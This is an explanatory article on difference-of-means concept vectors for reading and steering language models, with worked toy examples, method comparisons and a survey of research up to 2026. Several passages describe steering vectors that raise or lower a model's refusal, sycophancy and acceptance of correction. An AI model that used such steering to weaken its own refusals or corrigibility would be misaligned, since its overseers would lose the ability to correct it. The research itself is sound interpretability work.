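# Difference-of-means concept directions for reading and steering language models

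## What a difference-of-means direction is

A difference-of-means direction is a list of numbers that represents a concept inside a language model. Researchers run the model on some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, record the model's internal state on each, and subtract the average state for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They can use the direction to read how strongly the concept is present in the model's internal state on a new text. They can also steer the model by pushing its internal state towards the concept while it generates text. Researchers have built such directions for truth, refusal, flattery, emotions such as fear and calm, and mathematical ideas such as groups and rings.

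### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A point on graph paper can be written as a vector of two numbers. Each vector in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, has 1,600 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as taking the current vector, performing its computations and adding the result back on. Each token therefore has one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top, called the residual stream. Inside each layer, a component called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector over a sentence's full stop can hold information about the whole sentence. After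 the last layer, the model converts the vector over the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. A 100-token text in a 28-layer model yields 2,800 activations. Each layer takes as input what the earlier layers left in the residual stream, so changing one activation can alter everything the model computes from it, including the next word.

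### The formula

The difference-of-means direction, also called the concept vector, is

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

where the first mean runs over activations on texts that contain the concept and the second over activations on texts that do not. The texts in the second group are the baseline. Both means must come from the same layer, but the groups need not be the same size.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, and the concept is weddings. Two texts about weddings give the activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two texts about other things give (1,2) and (1,0). The mean is (4,2) for the wedding texts and (1,1) for the others, so v = (4,2) − (1,1) = (3,1). On a graph, v is the arrow from the mean of the other texts to the mean of the wedding texts.

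Some researchers pair each text with one from the other group and average the differences within the pairs. This gives the same result as subtracting one group's mean from the other's. In the example, the differences are (3,1) − (1,2) = (2,−1) and (5,3) − (1,0) = (4,3), which average to (3,1) again. Pairing is still useful because it helps keep the two groups alike in everything but the concept.

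### Reading

A reading, or score, measures how far an activation lies along v. To compute it, one subtracts a reference point m from the activation x, multiplies the result by v entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the length of v:

reading = (x − m) · v / ‖v‖

In the toy model, the length of v is √(3² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.16. A natural reference point is the midpoint between the two means, (2.5,1.5). If a new text gives the activation (4,0), its offset from the midpoint is (1.5,−1.5). The dot product of this offset with v is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3, and dividing by the length of v gives a reading of 3/√10, or about 0.95. The reading is positive, so the text falls on the wedding side. Its second number is lower than that of either wedding text, but the first number counts three times as much.

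| Text | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding | (3,1) | 0.32 |
| Wedding | (5,3) | 2.85 |
| Other | (1,2) | −1.26 |
| Other | (1,0) | −1.90 |
| New | (4,0) | 0.95 |

A different reference point would shift every reading by the same amount without changing their order. The usual measure of a reading, the AUROC, depends only on that order. It is the chance that a random input with the concept scores above a random input without it. An AUROC of 1 means the ordering is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance. In the table, both wedding texts score above both of the others, so the AUROC is 1. If we add a third text that is not about weddings, with the activation (3,2), its reading is 0.63, which is higher than that of one of the wedding texts. Five of the six pairs of a wedding text and another text are then in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.83.

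The perfect score was inflated because v was computed from the same four texts it was used to score. Without the text at (5,3), v would have been (2,0). In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, a study of mathematical concepts, Gangloff (2026) avoids this problem by leaving each text out of the concept vector used to score it.

A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a label from activations. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it also defines a direction. Training picks the weights that best sort the examples, whereas v is just the difference between the two means. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) explains that if a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 1, a flat boundary completely separates the two conditions at that layer. Some papers also call a reading along a mean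 difference a "probe".

### Steering

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of a direction. In the toy model, adding 2 units along v moves the activation (1,1) to about (2.90,1.63) and raises its reading by exactly 2, from −1.58 to 0.42. Adding all of v, which is 3.16 units long, would move (1,1), the average for texts on other subjects, to (4,2), the average for wedding texts.

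Arithmetic guarantees only that the reading changes. In a real model, the later layers take the shifted activation as input, and we need an experiment to find out whether the model then writes about weddings.

Steering strength is the length, or norm, of the added vector. Researchers often give it as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer. The four activations in the toy model have an average length of about 3.06, so adding a vector of length 2 gives a strength of about 0.65.

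### The assumption behind the method

Subtracting the mean activations of two groups of texts always gives a vector, even if the texts were sorted at random. The vector is meaningful only if the model represents the concept as a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current wording to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and counts 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025.

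Why the hypothesis would justify the formula is easiest to see by writing an activation as a sum:

x = c + a·d + n

Here c is whatever all the texts have in common, d is the direction of the concept, a is the amount of the concept in this text, and n is everything else about the text. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's removes c and leaves d times the difference in the average amount of the concept, plus the difference between the two averages of n. If n has the same average in both groups, that last term is zero and v points along d. We can suppose this is true in the toy model. The wedding texts lie at (1,1) and (−1,−1) from their mean, the other texts lie at (0,1) and (0,−1) from theirs, and the deviations cancel within each group.

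Two groups of real texts often differ in more than the concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a method for building contrasting texts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as common differences. A larger sample reduces random variation but does not remove these differences. If the wedding texts are systematically longer, v will partly reflect length no matter how many texts there are.

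Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The method only requires that the concept being studied has a direction in the chosen model and layer. But under this weaker assumption, success with one concept is poor evidence that the method will work for another. Most papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify steering or probing take it as given.

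### How the method took shape

The idea that subtracting vectors can isolate a meaning is older than today's language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in word vectors from an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the practice of defining a concept by a set of examples. To get a vector for "striped" in an image classifier, they collected photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations. They took the vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and called it a concept activation vector. It is a probe direction, not a difference of means. They used it to measure how sensitive the network's "zebra" prediction was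 to stripes. Because random photographs would also yield a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and kept a concept only if its results stayed consistent.

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared several directions for steering a model toward more truthful answers. One, which they called the mass mean shift, runs from the mean activation on false answers to the mean activation on truthful ones. They applied it to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, rather than to the residual stream.

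In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered models with a vector computed from only two prompts, a method they named activation addition. They subtracted the residual stream activations on "Hate" from those on "Love", scaled the difference, and added it to the residual stream while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Because the method took the difference between two activations rather than two means, the vector also included anything peculiar to the two prompts.

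In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treat reading and steering as two halves of a single programme, and warn that what works for reading may not work for steering. Their default direction is the first principal component of the differences between activations, which is the line along which those differences vary most. They mention the difference between group means as an alternative.

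Marks and Tegmark (2023) made the mean difference a subject of study in its own right in *The Geometry of Truth*. They took simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", subtracted the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones, and called the resulting classifier a mass-mean probe. They then added the difference vector to the activations on false statements to test whether the model would label them true.

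Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced Turner's single pair with hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise left by a single pair. They built vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Llama 2 endorsed a user's plan to eat dessert at every meal when they added the sycophancy vector, and advised a balanced diet when they subtracted it. Later papers often cite this work under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky.

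### What the user has to choose

The formula leaves many choices to researchers, who make them differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 171 emotion words and 1,200 short stories for each word. Their procedure and three others compare as follows.

| | Texts with the concept | Baseline | Token | Layer | Unit of strength |
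|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | True statements | False statements | Punctuation at the end | 15 in LLaMA-2-13B | Distance between the two means, as the probe measures it |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Questions with the letter for the behaviour | The same questions with the other letter | The answer letter | 13 in the 7B model | Multiples of v itself |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Stories about one emotion | Mean over all the emotions | Average from the 50th token on | About two-thirds of the way up | Fraction of the average norm |
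| Gangloff | Texts that use one mathematical concept | Mean over all the concepts | The last token | A range from a quarter of the way up to the second-to-last | Fraction of the median norm |

The texts and the baseline together determine which concept v represents. Subtracting the mean activation on stories about calm from the mean activation on stories about fear gives one vector. Subtracting the average over 171 emotions instead gives a different vector, though a user might label both "fear".

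*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to choose a layer and token position. Researchers compute a candidate vector for each combination under consideration, then select one, either by hand, according to which steers best, or by some statistic. Ten token positions in a 28-layer model give 280 candidates.

The token is one part of the reading frame, which also includes the wording around the text and the speaker whose turn the token falls in. Researchers can build a vector in one frame and use it in another. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors by averaging over the tokens of stories, but they scored users' messages at a single token, the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply begins.

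Strength matters only for steering, and published values are hard to compare because papers have conventionally given them as bare multipliers. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out that the typical activation norm grows with model size. The length of v also varies between concepts, so the same multiplier can be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another. Scaling v to length 1 and stating the push as a fraction of the activation norm corrects for both differences.

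## How the mean difference compares with other directions

The mean difference is one of several directions that researchers compute from the same activations, and the best choice depends on whether the goal is reading or steering. In a toy model where we can calculate everything, the best classifier reads a concept more accurately than the mean difference does, but steering along the classifier's direction also changes something the concept doesn't affect. Experiments on real language models only partly support these results.

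### A better reading and a worse push

Another toy model also has activations made of two numbers. The first number rises when a text is about weddings or is formal, and the second rises only with formality. Wedding texts and other texts are equally formal on average, so the other texts average (0,0), the wedding texts average (1,0), and the mean difference v is (1,0). Within each group, the activations are Gaussian (bell-shaped), both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

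Reading along v means looking at the first number alone. For Gaussian groups with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where the gap is the distance between the two groups' average readings, the spread is the standard deviation of the readings within a group, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here the gap and the spread are both 1, so the AUROC is Φ(0.71), or about 0.76.

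The second number can't separate the groups by itself, since both have the same average, but it helps show how much of the first number comes from formality. A text at (1,1) has the same first number as the average wedding text, but its second number is also high, so formality is the likelier explanation. We can correct for formality by scoring each text as its first number minus 0.8 times its second. The gap between the groups stays at 1, while the spread falls from 1 to √(1 − 1.28 + 0.64) = 0.6. The AUROC rises to Φ(1.18), or about 0.88.

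The new score is a reading along (1,−0.8), the direction of the whitened difference Σ⁻¹v. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances within a group. In the example, Σ⁻¹v is (2.78,−2.22), which is parallel to (1,−0.8). For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance, no classifier orders the texts better than this score.

The ranking reverses for steering, where v works better than (1,−0.8). Adding v to the average text on other subjects moves it from (0,0) to (1,0), the average wedding text. Adding (1,−0.8) instead moves it to (1,−0.8), which makes the text less formal as well as more about weddings. Among wedding texts whose first number is 1, the second number averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the steered activation is 1.33 standard deviations below that average.

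Wedding texts average 1 point more than other texts on the corrected score, but adding (1,−0.8) raises the score by 1.64. Someone who checked the steering by computing this score on the steered activation would miss the problem and think the steering had worked especially well.

### What each method optimises

Logistic regression finds the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. It doesn't need a covariance matrix, but with unlimited texts from the toy model it would find the whitened direction. Linear regression, which predicts the label as a number, would find it too.

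Σ is harder to estimate and invert for real activations. In GPT-2-XL, it has about 1.28 million distinct entries, and the estimated matrix has no inverse if there are fewer texts than the 1,600 numbers in an activation. A common remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting. Adding 1 in the toy model changes the direction from (1,−0.8) to (1,−0.4), and larger constants bring it as close to v as we like. A classifier's direction similarly depends on how long it is trained. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the first training step from near-zero weights points close to the mean difference, while later steps can move well away from it. Two researchers who both report a "logistic regression direction" may therefore have quite different vectors.

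Zou and colleagues use the first principal component of the paired differences by default. This is the direction along which the differences vary most, which need not be the direction of the concept. If we pair the toy texts at random, the differences vary most along (1,1), because formality moves both numbers together. Reading along (1,1) gives an AUROC of only 0.65. With perfect pairs, which all differ by exactly the same vector, the differences do not vary and the component is undefined.

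Some versions avoid this problem. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random before finding the component. Identical differences then become a mix of v and −v, so the line of greatest variation runs along v. Results for "PCA", the usual label for principal component methods, depend heavily on this detail.

A recursive feature machine fits a nonlinear predictor of the label and uses the direction along which the prediction changes most. In the toy model, the probability that a text is about weddings changes only along (1,−0.8), so with enough data this method would also find the whitened direction.

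| Method | What it optimises | Data it needs | Direction in the example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Squared error after shifting one group towards the other | Two labelled groups | (1,0) | 0.76 |
| Whitened difference | Gap between the groups relative to the spread | Two labelled groups and their covariance | (1,−0.8) | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression | Probability of the correct labels | Two labelled groups | (1,−0.8) | 0.88 |
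| First principal component | Variance of the paired differences | Pairs | (1,1) | 0.65 |
| Recursive feature machine | Squared error of a nonlinear predictor | Labelled texts; labels can be graded | (1,−0.8) | 0.88 |

The last three directions assume unlimited data, and the principal component also assumes random pairs and no random signs.

### Patterns and filters

Brain-imaging researchers faced the same split between reading and steering directions. A classifier trained to tell two mental states apart from scalp electrodes can give large weights to electrodes that don't pick up the relevant brain activity, so a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with two channels, one that records a brain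 signal plus a heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the classifier gives both channels equally large weights, even though the second contains no brain signal.

They call the two kinds of vector patterns and filters. A pattern describes how strongly a signal shows up in each channel, and a filter is a set of weights that extracts the signal from the channels. In a two-channel Gaussian example much like the one above, they identify the mean difference as the pattern. The best filter there gives the channel whose average is the same in both conditions twice as much weight as the other channel.

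Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it back into a pattern, up to scale. In the wedding example, Σ times (1,−0.8) is (0.36,0), which is parallel to v. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this conversion on magnetic recordings of brain activity, because raw decoder weights can be large at places that only help to cancel noise.

The pattern seems better suited to steering, which adds a signal to the activation, and the filter to reading, which extracts one. The analogy with scalp electrodes is limited, however, because electrodes only record, whereas later layers of a language model compute with the activation and may respond to some directions much more than to others. The pattern shows how the concept changes an activation at one layer, but not which part of that change the later layers use to predict the next word.

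Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that the same direction can both detect a concept and steer a model. Telling English from Chinese is trivial, and they see no prior reason why a direction that does so should also make a model translate, but in their experiments it does. They call the link between detecting and steering a fundamental open question.

### The worst-case argument

The pattern argument assumes that we know what the concept is, but the model may use a slightly different one. For example, a researcher might label statements true or false while the model tracks what most people believe. Nora Belrose argued in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that the mean difference is the safest direction to add in this situation.

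Suppose the model's own version of the concept corresponds to a linear score, β · x + α, where x is the activation and β is unknown. Adding a vector u to the activation changes this score by u · β. For a given length, the most effective u would point along β. Because β is unknown, Belrose looks for the u with the best worst-case result over all plausible values of β.

The argument defines "plausible" very loosely. The score must predict the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error that falls as the score moves towards the correct label. The error measures used in logistic regression and most other classifiers meet these conditions.

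The proof has two main steps:

1. Every plausible β satisfies β · v > 0. If it did not, texts with the concept would score no higher on average than texts without it. Replacing every score with the overall average would then predict the labels at least as well, which contradicts the assumption. The converse also holds: any β with β · v > 0 becomes plausible with a suitable scale and offset.
2. Any push u that is not parallel to v has a part perpendicular to v. Since β can point any way at all in the perpendicular directions, some plausible β points strongly against that part, and u lowers its score. Only a push along v raises the score for every plausible β.

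The toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the model's own score uses β = (1,2). Reading along β gives an AUROC of 0.60 for weddings, which is poor but better than chance. Adding v raises the model's score by 1, while adding the whitened direction (1,−0.8) lowers it by 0.6. Steering with the whitened direction would therefore push this model away from its own concept of weddings, even though that direction is the better classifier.

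The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change and sets no minimum size, because β could be almost perpendicular to v. It also doesn't account for side effects. If the wedding texts had been more formal than the others, v would have included formality and still been optimal under the theorem. The worst case may also be far from the typical one, since training could make some values of β much more likely than others.

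A companion post from EleutherAI shows that if we know whether each text contains a concept, the smallest edit that hides the concept from every linear classifier is a shift along v. When the two groups are the same size, we add half of v to the vector of each text without the concept and subtract half of v from the vector of each text with it. In the toy model, both averages then meet at (0.5,0). The edit can leave nonlinear traces of the concept. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

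### The least-squares argument and its test

Im and Li justify the mean difference in another way. They take pairs of activations, h₋ without a behaviour and h₊ with it, and look for the single vector u that minimises the average of

‖h₊ − (h₋ + u)‖²

The mean difference, the average of h₊ − h₋, is the vector with the smallest average squared distance to the individual differences. This is true of the mean of any set of vectors, so the theorem adds little unless squared distance in activation space is a good measure of how well steering works, which has to be tested experimentally.

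One comparison of steering vectors used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and seven behaviours, including refusal and willingness to accept correction. Every method used the same layer, and the best multiplier for each vector was chosen using validation questions. For all seven behaviours, the mean difference produced the highest average probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions. For refusal, that probability was 87.5% with the mean difference, 79.2% with a classifier direction and 64.5% with the first principal component of the differences.

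The classifier's vector may have done worse partly because it was short. In plots for one behaviour, Im and Li found that it pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and they tried no multiplier above 3. When the model wrote free answers, the mean difference had the largest effect on only four of the seven behaviours, and the classifier had the largest effect on the other three. For accepting correction, the classifier shifted the ratings by 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference.

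Adding the mean-difference vector also did harm on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer. It reduced that answer's probability for every behaviour, by between 7 and 53 percentage points, while the classifier direction raised it slightly in each case. Im and Li attribute the harm to the fitting method, which finds the best shift for examples without the behaviour and ignores the effect on examples that already have it. A shorter mean-difference vector might do less harm, and the classifier's vector may have benefited from being shorter.

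### When the average fits few of the pairs

The best single shift can still be a poor match for the individual pairs. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset differ by (1,3) and half by (1,−3). The mean difference is (1,0), but its cosine similarity with each pair's difference is only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If the pairs had instead differed by (1,0.1) and (1,−0.1), the mean would have been the same and the cosine similarities above 0.99, so we can't tell from the mean difference alone which dataset it came from.

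In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours from multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B and the method of Panickssery and colleagues. They then measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference between two answers. The average shift was in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions the vector shifted the preference the wrong way. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

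Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered well. The first was how closely the pairs' differences aligned with the mean difference, measured by cosine similarity. The second was how well activations with and without the behaviour separated along the line between their two means. They formed two tight clusters on that line for the behaviours that steered best, but overlapped heavily for those that steered worst.

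Collecting more questions would not have fixed the poor cases, because vectors built from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions already had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. The average was stable but described few individual cases. With only 5 to 30 questions, sampling error was also a serious problem. A user can check agreement and separation before steering, using the activations already collected, though the evidence that these checks work comes from one model and one question format.

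*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) prefers layers where the paired differences are widely scattered, which seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding. In simultaneous steering tests, this rule beat one based on separation and agreement in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. The two findings can both be true because Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours at a single layer, while Nguyen and colleagues compared layers for the same behaviour, after rescaling the activations at each one. High agreement is better evidence that a behaviour has a usable direction than that a particular layer is the right place to apply it.

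### Recursive feature machines

All the linear methods work poorly when a concept does not correspond to moving one way along a line. Suppose the concept is strong emotion, calm texts lie at (0,0), and emotional texts lie at (2,0) if joyful and (−2,0) if angry. With equal numbers of joyful and angry texts, the mean difference is zero, even though the first coordinate is zero for every calm text and nonzero for every emotional one.

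Recursive feature machines, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, can handle this case. The procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. Predict the label of an activation from its similarity to the training activations. At first, similarity depends on ordinary distance.
2. At each training activation, compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the predicted label rises fastest.
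3. Multiply each gradient by itself to form a matrix (its outer product), and average these matrices over the training set.
4. Use the average matrix to redefine distance, so that directions with large gradients count for more, and return to step 1.

The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of the final matrix, which is the direction along which the gradients are largest overall. In the emotion example, the gradients point right on one side and left on the other. They would cancel in an ordinary average, but a vector and its opposite have the same outer product, so the method still finds the horizontal axis. The outer product loses the sign, which researchers restore by checking which end of the axis goes with the label. In this example neither end goes with the label, and pushing in either direction would produce only one kind of emotion.

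Beaglehole and colleagues report that detectors built with recursive feature machines beat earlier activation-based detectors on seven benchmarks for problems such as hallucination and toxicity. The comparison does not include the mean difference, and part of the gain came from combining several layers. They did test the mean difference in their steering experiments. When they steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, the recursive feature machine did best, and linear and logistic regression also beat the mean difference. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

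*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of bacteria or the outlook of a number theorist. With the best rule for choosing tokens, the recursive feature machine scored 78.2%, the mean difference 74.4%, the principal component 73.8%, logistic regression 69.7% and linear regression 50.8%. The choice of token mattered far more than the choice between the top methods, as the mean difference scored 24.3% with a poorly chosen token. The principal component came close to the mean difference here, unlike in Im and Li's tests, probably because this version does not subtract the average difference first.

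Linear regression scored poorly, as the distinction between patterns and filters would suggest. The recursive feature machine's success is harder to explain, because in the toy model it finds the same filter as linear regression. It may do better because some concepts are not linear, or because it behaves differently with a few hundred texts than with unlimited data. Radhakrishnan helped invent the method and co-wrote both studies, so an independent comparison would be valuable. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests image models, found that simple statistical directions often steered better than trained classifiers on its cleaner datasets, despite detecting the concept less well. Principal component methods, rather than the mean difference, performed best there.

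In the 512-concept study, better labels improved scores further, beyond the gain from the choice of token. An instruction such as "personify someone who is afraid of marriage" affects some prompts much more than others, yet the usual label is 1 for every prompt with the instruction. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced that 1 with a measure of the attention from the chosen token to the instruction. The recursive feature machine's score rose from 78.2% to 94.8%, and linear regression's rose from 50.8% to 83.5%. Both are well above the 74.4% that the mean difference had reached with ordinary labels.

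They left the mean difference out of this test because its formula doesn't handle graded labels. The second EleutherAI post proves that the mean difference is proportional to the covariance between the activations and a label of 0 or 1, so a natural extension is to compute the same covariance with graded labels. The resulting vector counts strong examples more heavily than weak ones and still requires no classifier. How well it would steer a model is an open question.

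## What is contrasted with what

The two groups of texts define the concept, because any average difference between them enters the mean-difference vector, whether or not the researcher intended it.

### What survives the subtraction

Splitting the last term of the earlier formula, x = c + a·d + n, into a confound and noise gives

x = c + a·d + b·e + ε

Here a and d are still the amount and the direction of the concept. The direction e belongs to the confound, a property that tends to accompany the concept in these particular texts, and b is the amount of that property. The last part, ε, is noise that has nothing to do with which group the text is in. Subtracting the means gives

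v = Δa·d + Δb·e + noise

where Δa and Δb are the differences between the groups' average amounts. The noise has a typical length of s·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is the typical length of ε and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups.

In the wedding example, suppose formality is the confound. Let d and e be perpendicular unit vectors, let a be 1 for wedding texts and 0 for the others, and let s be 5. If 70% of the wedding texts and 20% of the others are formal, Δb is 0.5. With 50 texts in each group, the noise in v is about as long as the concept part, and the cosine similarity between v and d is about 0.67. With 5,000 texts in each group, the noise is a tenth as long and the cosine similarity rises to 0.89. More texts barely raise it further, because the formality part still has length 0.5. Removing that part requires changing the texts so that both groups are equally formal.

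A strong enough confound can reverse the vector. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) built two vectors by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on correct ones, using 80 question pairs for each. The model assigned higher probability to the correct answers in one set and to the wrong answers in the other. The two vectors pointed in opposing directions in the projection used to compare them, although "correct" and "wrong" meant the same thing in both sets.

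### An opposite or an absence

Even without confounds, a concept such as positive sentiment has more than one natural contrast. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, give the example of "This film is wonderful". A researcher can contrast it with "This film is awful", which expresses the opposite opinion, or with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses no opinion.

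Suppose the first number in an activation is how positive a sentence is and the second is how opinionated it is. The wonderful, awful and neutral sentences might then lie at (1,1), (−1,1) and (0,0). Wonderful minus awful is (2,0), which is pure positivity, because both sentences are equally opinionated. Wonderful minus neutral is (1,1), which is positivity and opinion in equal parts. Averaging the wonderful and awful activations and subtracting the neutral one gives (0,1), a vector for having an opinion, whether positive or negative.

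The difference affects steering. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) tried to strengthen whichever sentiment a prompt already had, using the small model Gemma 2 2B. The positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones. Reversing the vector gave 0.21 on positive prompts and 0.72 on negative ones. We would expect this from (2,0), which can only strengthen one opinion by weakening the other. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call positive minus negative "bipolar", while the *Conceptors* paper calls it "unipolar", so comparing the two papers requires checking their formulas.

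### Matched pairs

Panickssery and colleagues use pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the answer letter. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. One copy of the question ends in A and the other in B. The vector is the difference between the activations at the two letters, averaged over all the questions.

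Subtracting activations within each pair cancels the topic, length and wording of the question but leaves the difference in answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model's layers.

Whether the letter ends up in the vector depends on how the researcher assigns the answers. Let g be the part of the difference due to the behaviour and l the part due to having A rather than B. A question where A marks the behaviour contributes g + l, and a question where B marks it contributes g − l. If a share p of the questions use A, the average is

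v = g + (2p − 1)·l

With p at one half the letter cancels. With p at 0.7, the vector keeps 0.4 of it.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of giving each answer letter a fixed meaning. They used NormBank, a dataset of social situations labelled taboo, normal or expected. Each pair described the same behaviour in the same setting, but under different circumstances that changed its label, for example from taboo to expected. The options were always A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and they took the activation from the token just before the answer. A vector from taboo to expected could therefore just as well represent the change of letter from A to C.

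To separate steering towards an answer's letter from steering towards its meaning, researchers kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. Under the original assignment, steering shifted the log-likelihood margin between the target answer and its alternative by 4.63 on average. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning was between −0.97 and 2.18. One component of the vector, lying along directions that change the letters' probabilities, had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and retained 96.3% of the letter effect.

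The problem varies by dataset and model. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the old letter had a larger effect than the meaning on average over four models, though the meaning had the larger effect in one of them, Qwen. The meaning also had the larger effect on Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, acceptable or good. Anyone who builds a vector from multiple-choice questions can check for this problem by relabelling the options and measuring the gain again.

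### One word against a hundred

Many concepts have no opposite to pair them with. There is no obvious counterpart to bread. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed vectors for dozens of such words to test whether Claude models notice a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations. The recipe compares each word with an average word:

1. Put each of 100 baseline words into the request "Tell me about {word}".
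2. Record the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and average over the 100 words.
3. Record the activation at the same place for the concept word, such as "bread", and subtract the average.

The chat format and the request to explain something are the same for every word, so they cancel. The difference keeps whatever distinguishes bread from the average baseline word, including anything peculiar to "bread" as a word, since the concept's side has only one activation and no averaging to dilute it. Lindsey also points out that the negative of such a vector has no obvious meaning. Subtracting a love-minus-hate vector pushes towards hate, but bread has no opposite to push towards.

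Later studies kept the idea but changed the prompts and baselines. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the sentence "Here is a word:" followed by the concept, with 99 baseline words, and averages over the concept word's tokens. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses 50 baseline words for concrete nouns. For abstract concepts such as betrayal, it uses 20 sentences that illustrate the concept and 20 that illustrate a contrasting one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) averages over an entire English vocabulary.

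### Do the baseline words matter?

A vector for bread built this way depends on the 100 other words that form the baseline as well as on "bread", so the choice of those words may be partly responsible for any effect of steering with it. Changing the baseline shifts every concept's vector by the same amount, the old baseline mean minus the new one. Each vector may then point in a different direction, but the difference between the bread vector and the justice vector stays the same.

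How far a concept vector moves when the baseline words change depends on how the new words differ from the old. Suppose we draw the concept word and the words in both baselines at random from the same population. The mean of n baseline words tends to get closer to the population mean as n grows, and the expected cosine similarity between the concept's vectors under the two baselines is roughly n/(n + 1). That is 0.5 for one word, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for 100, so swapping one random list of 100 words for another should make little difference.

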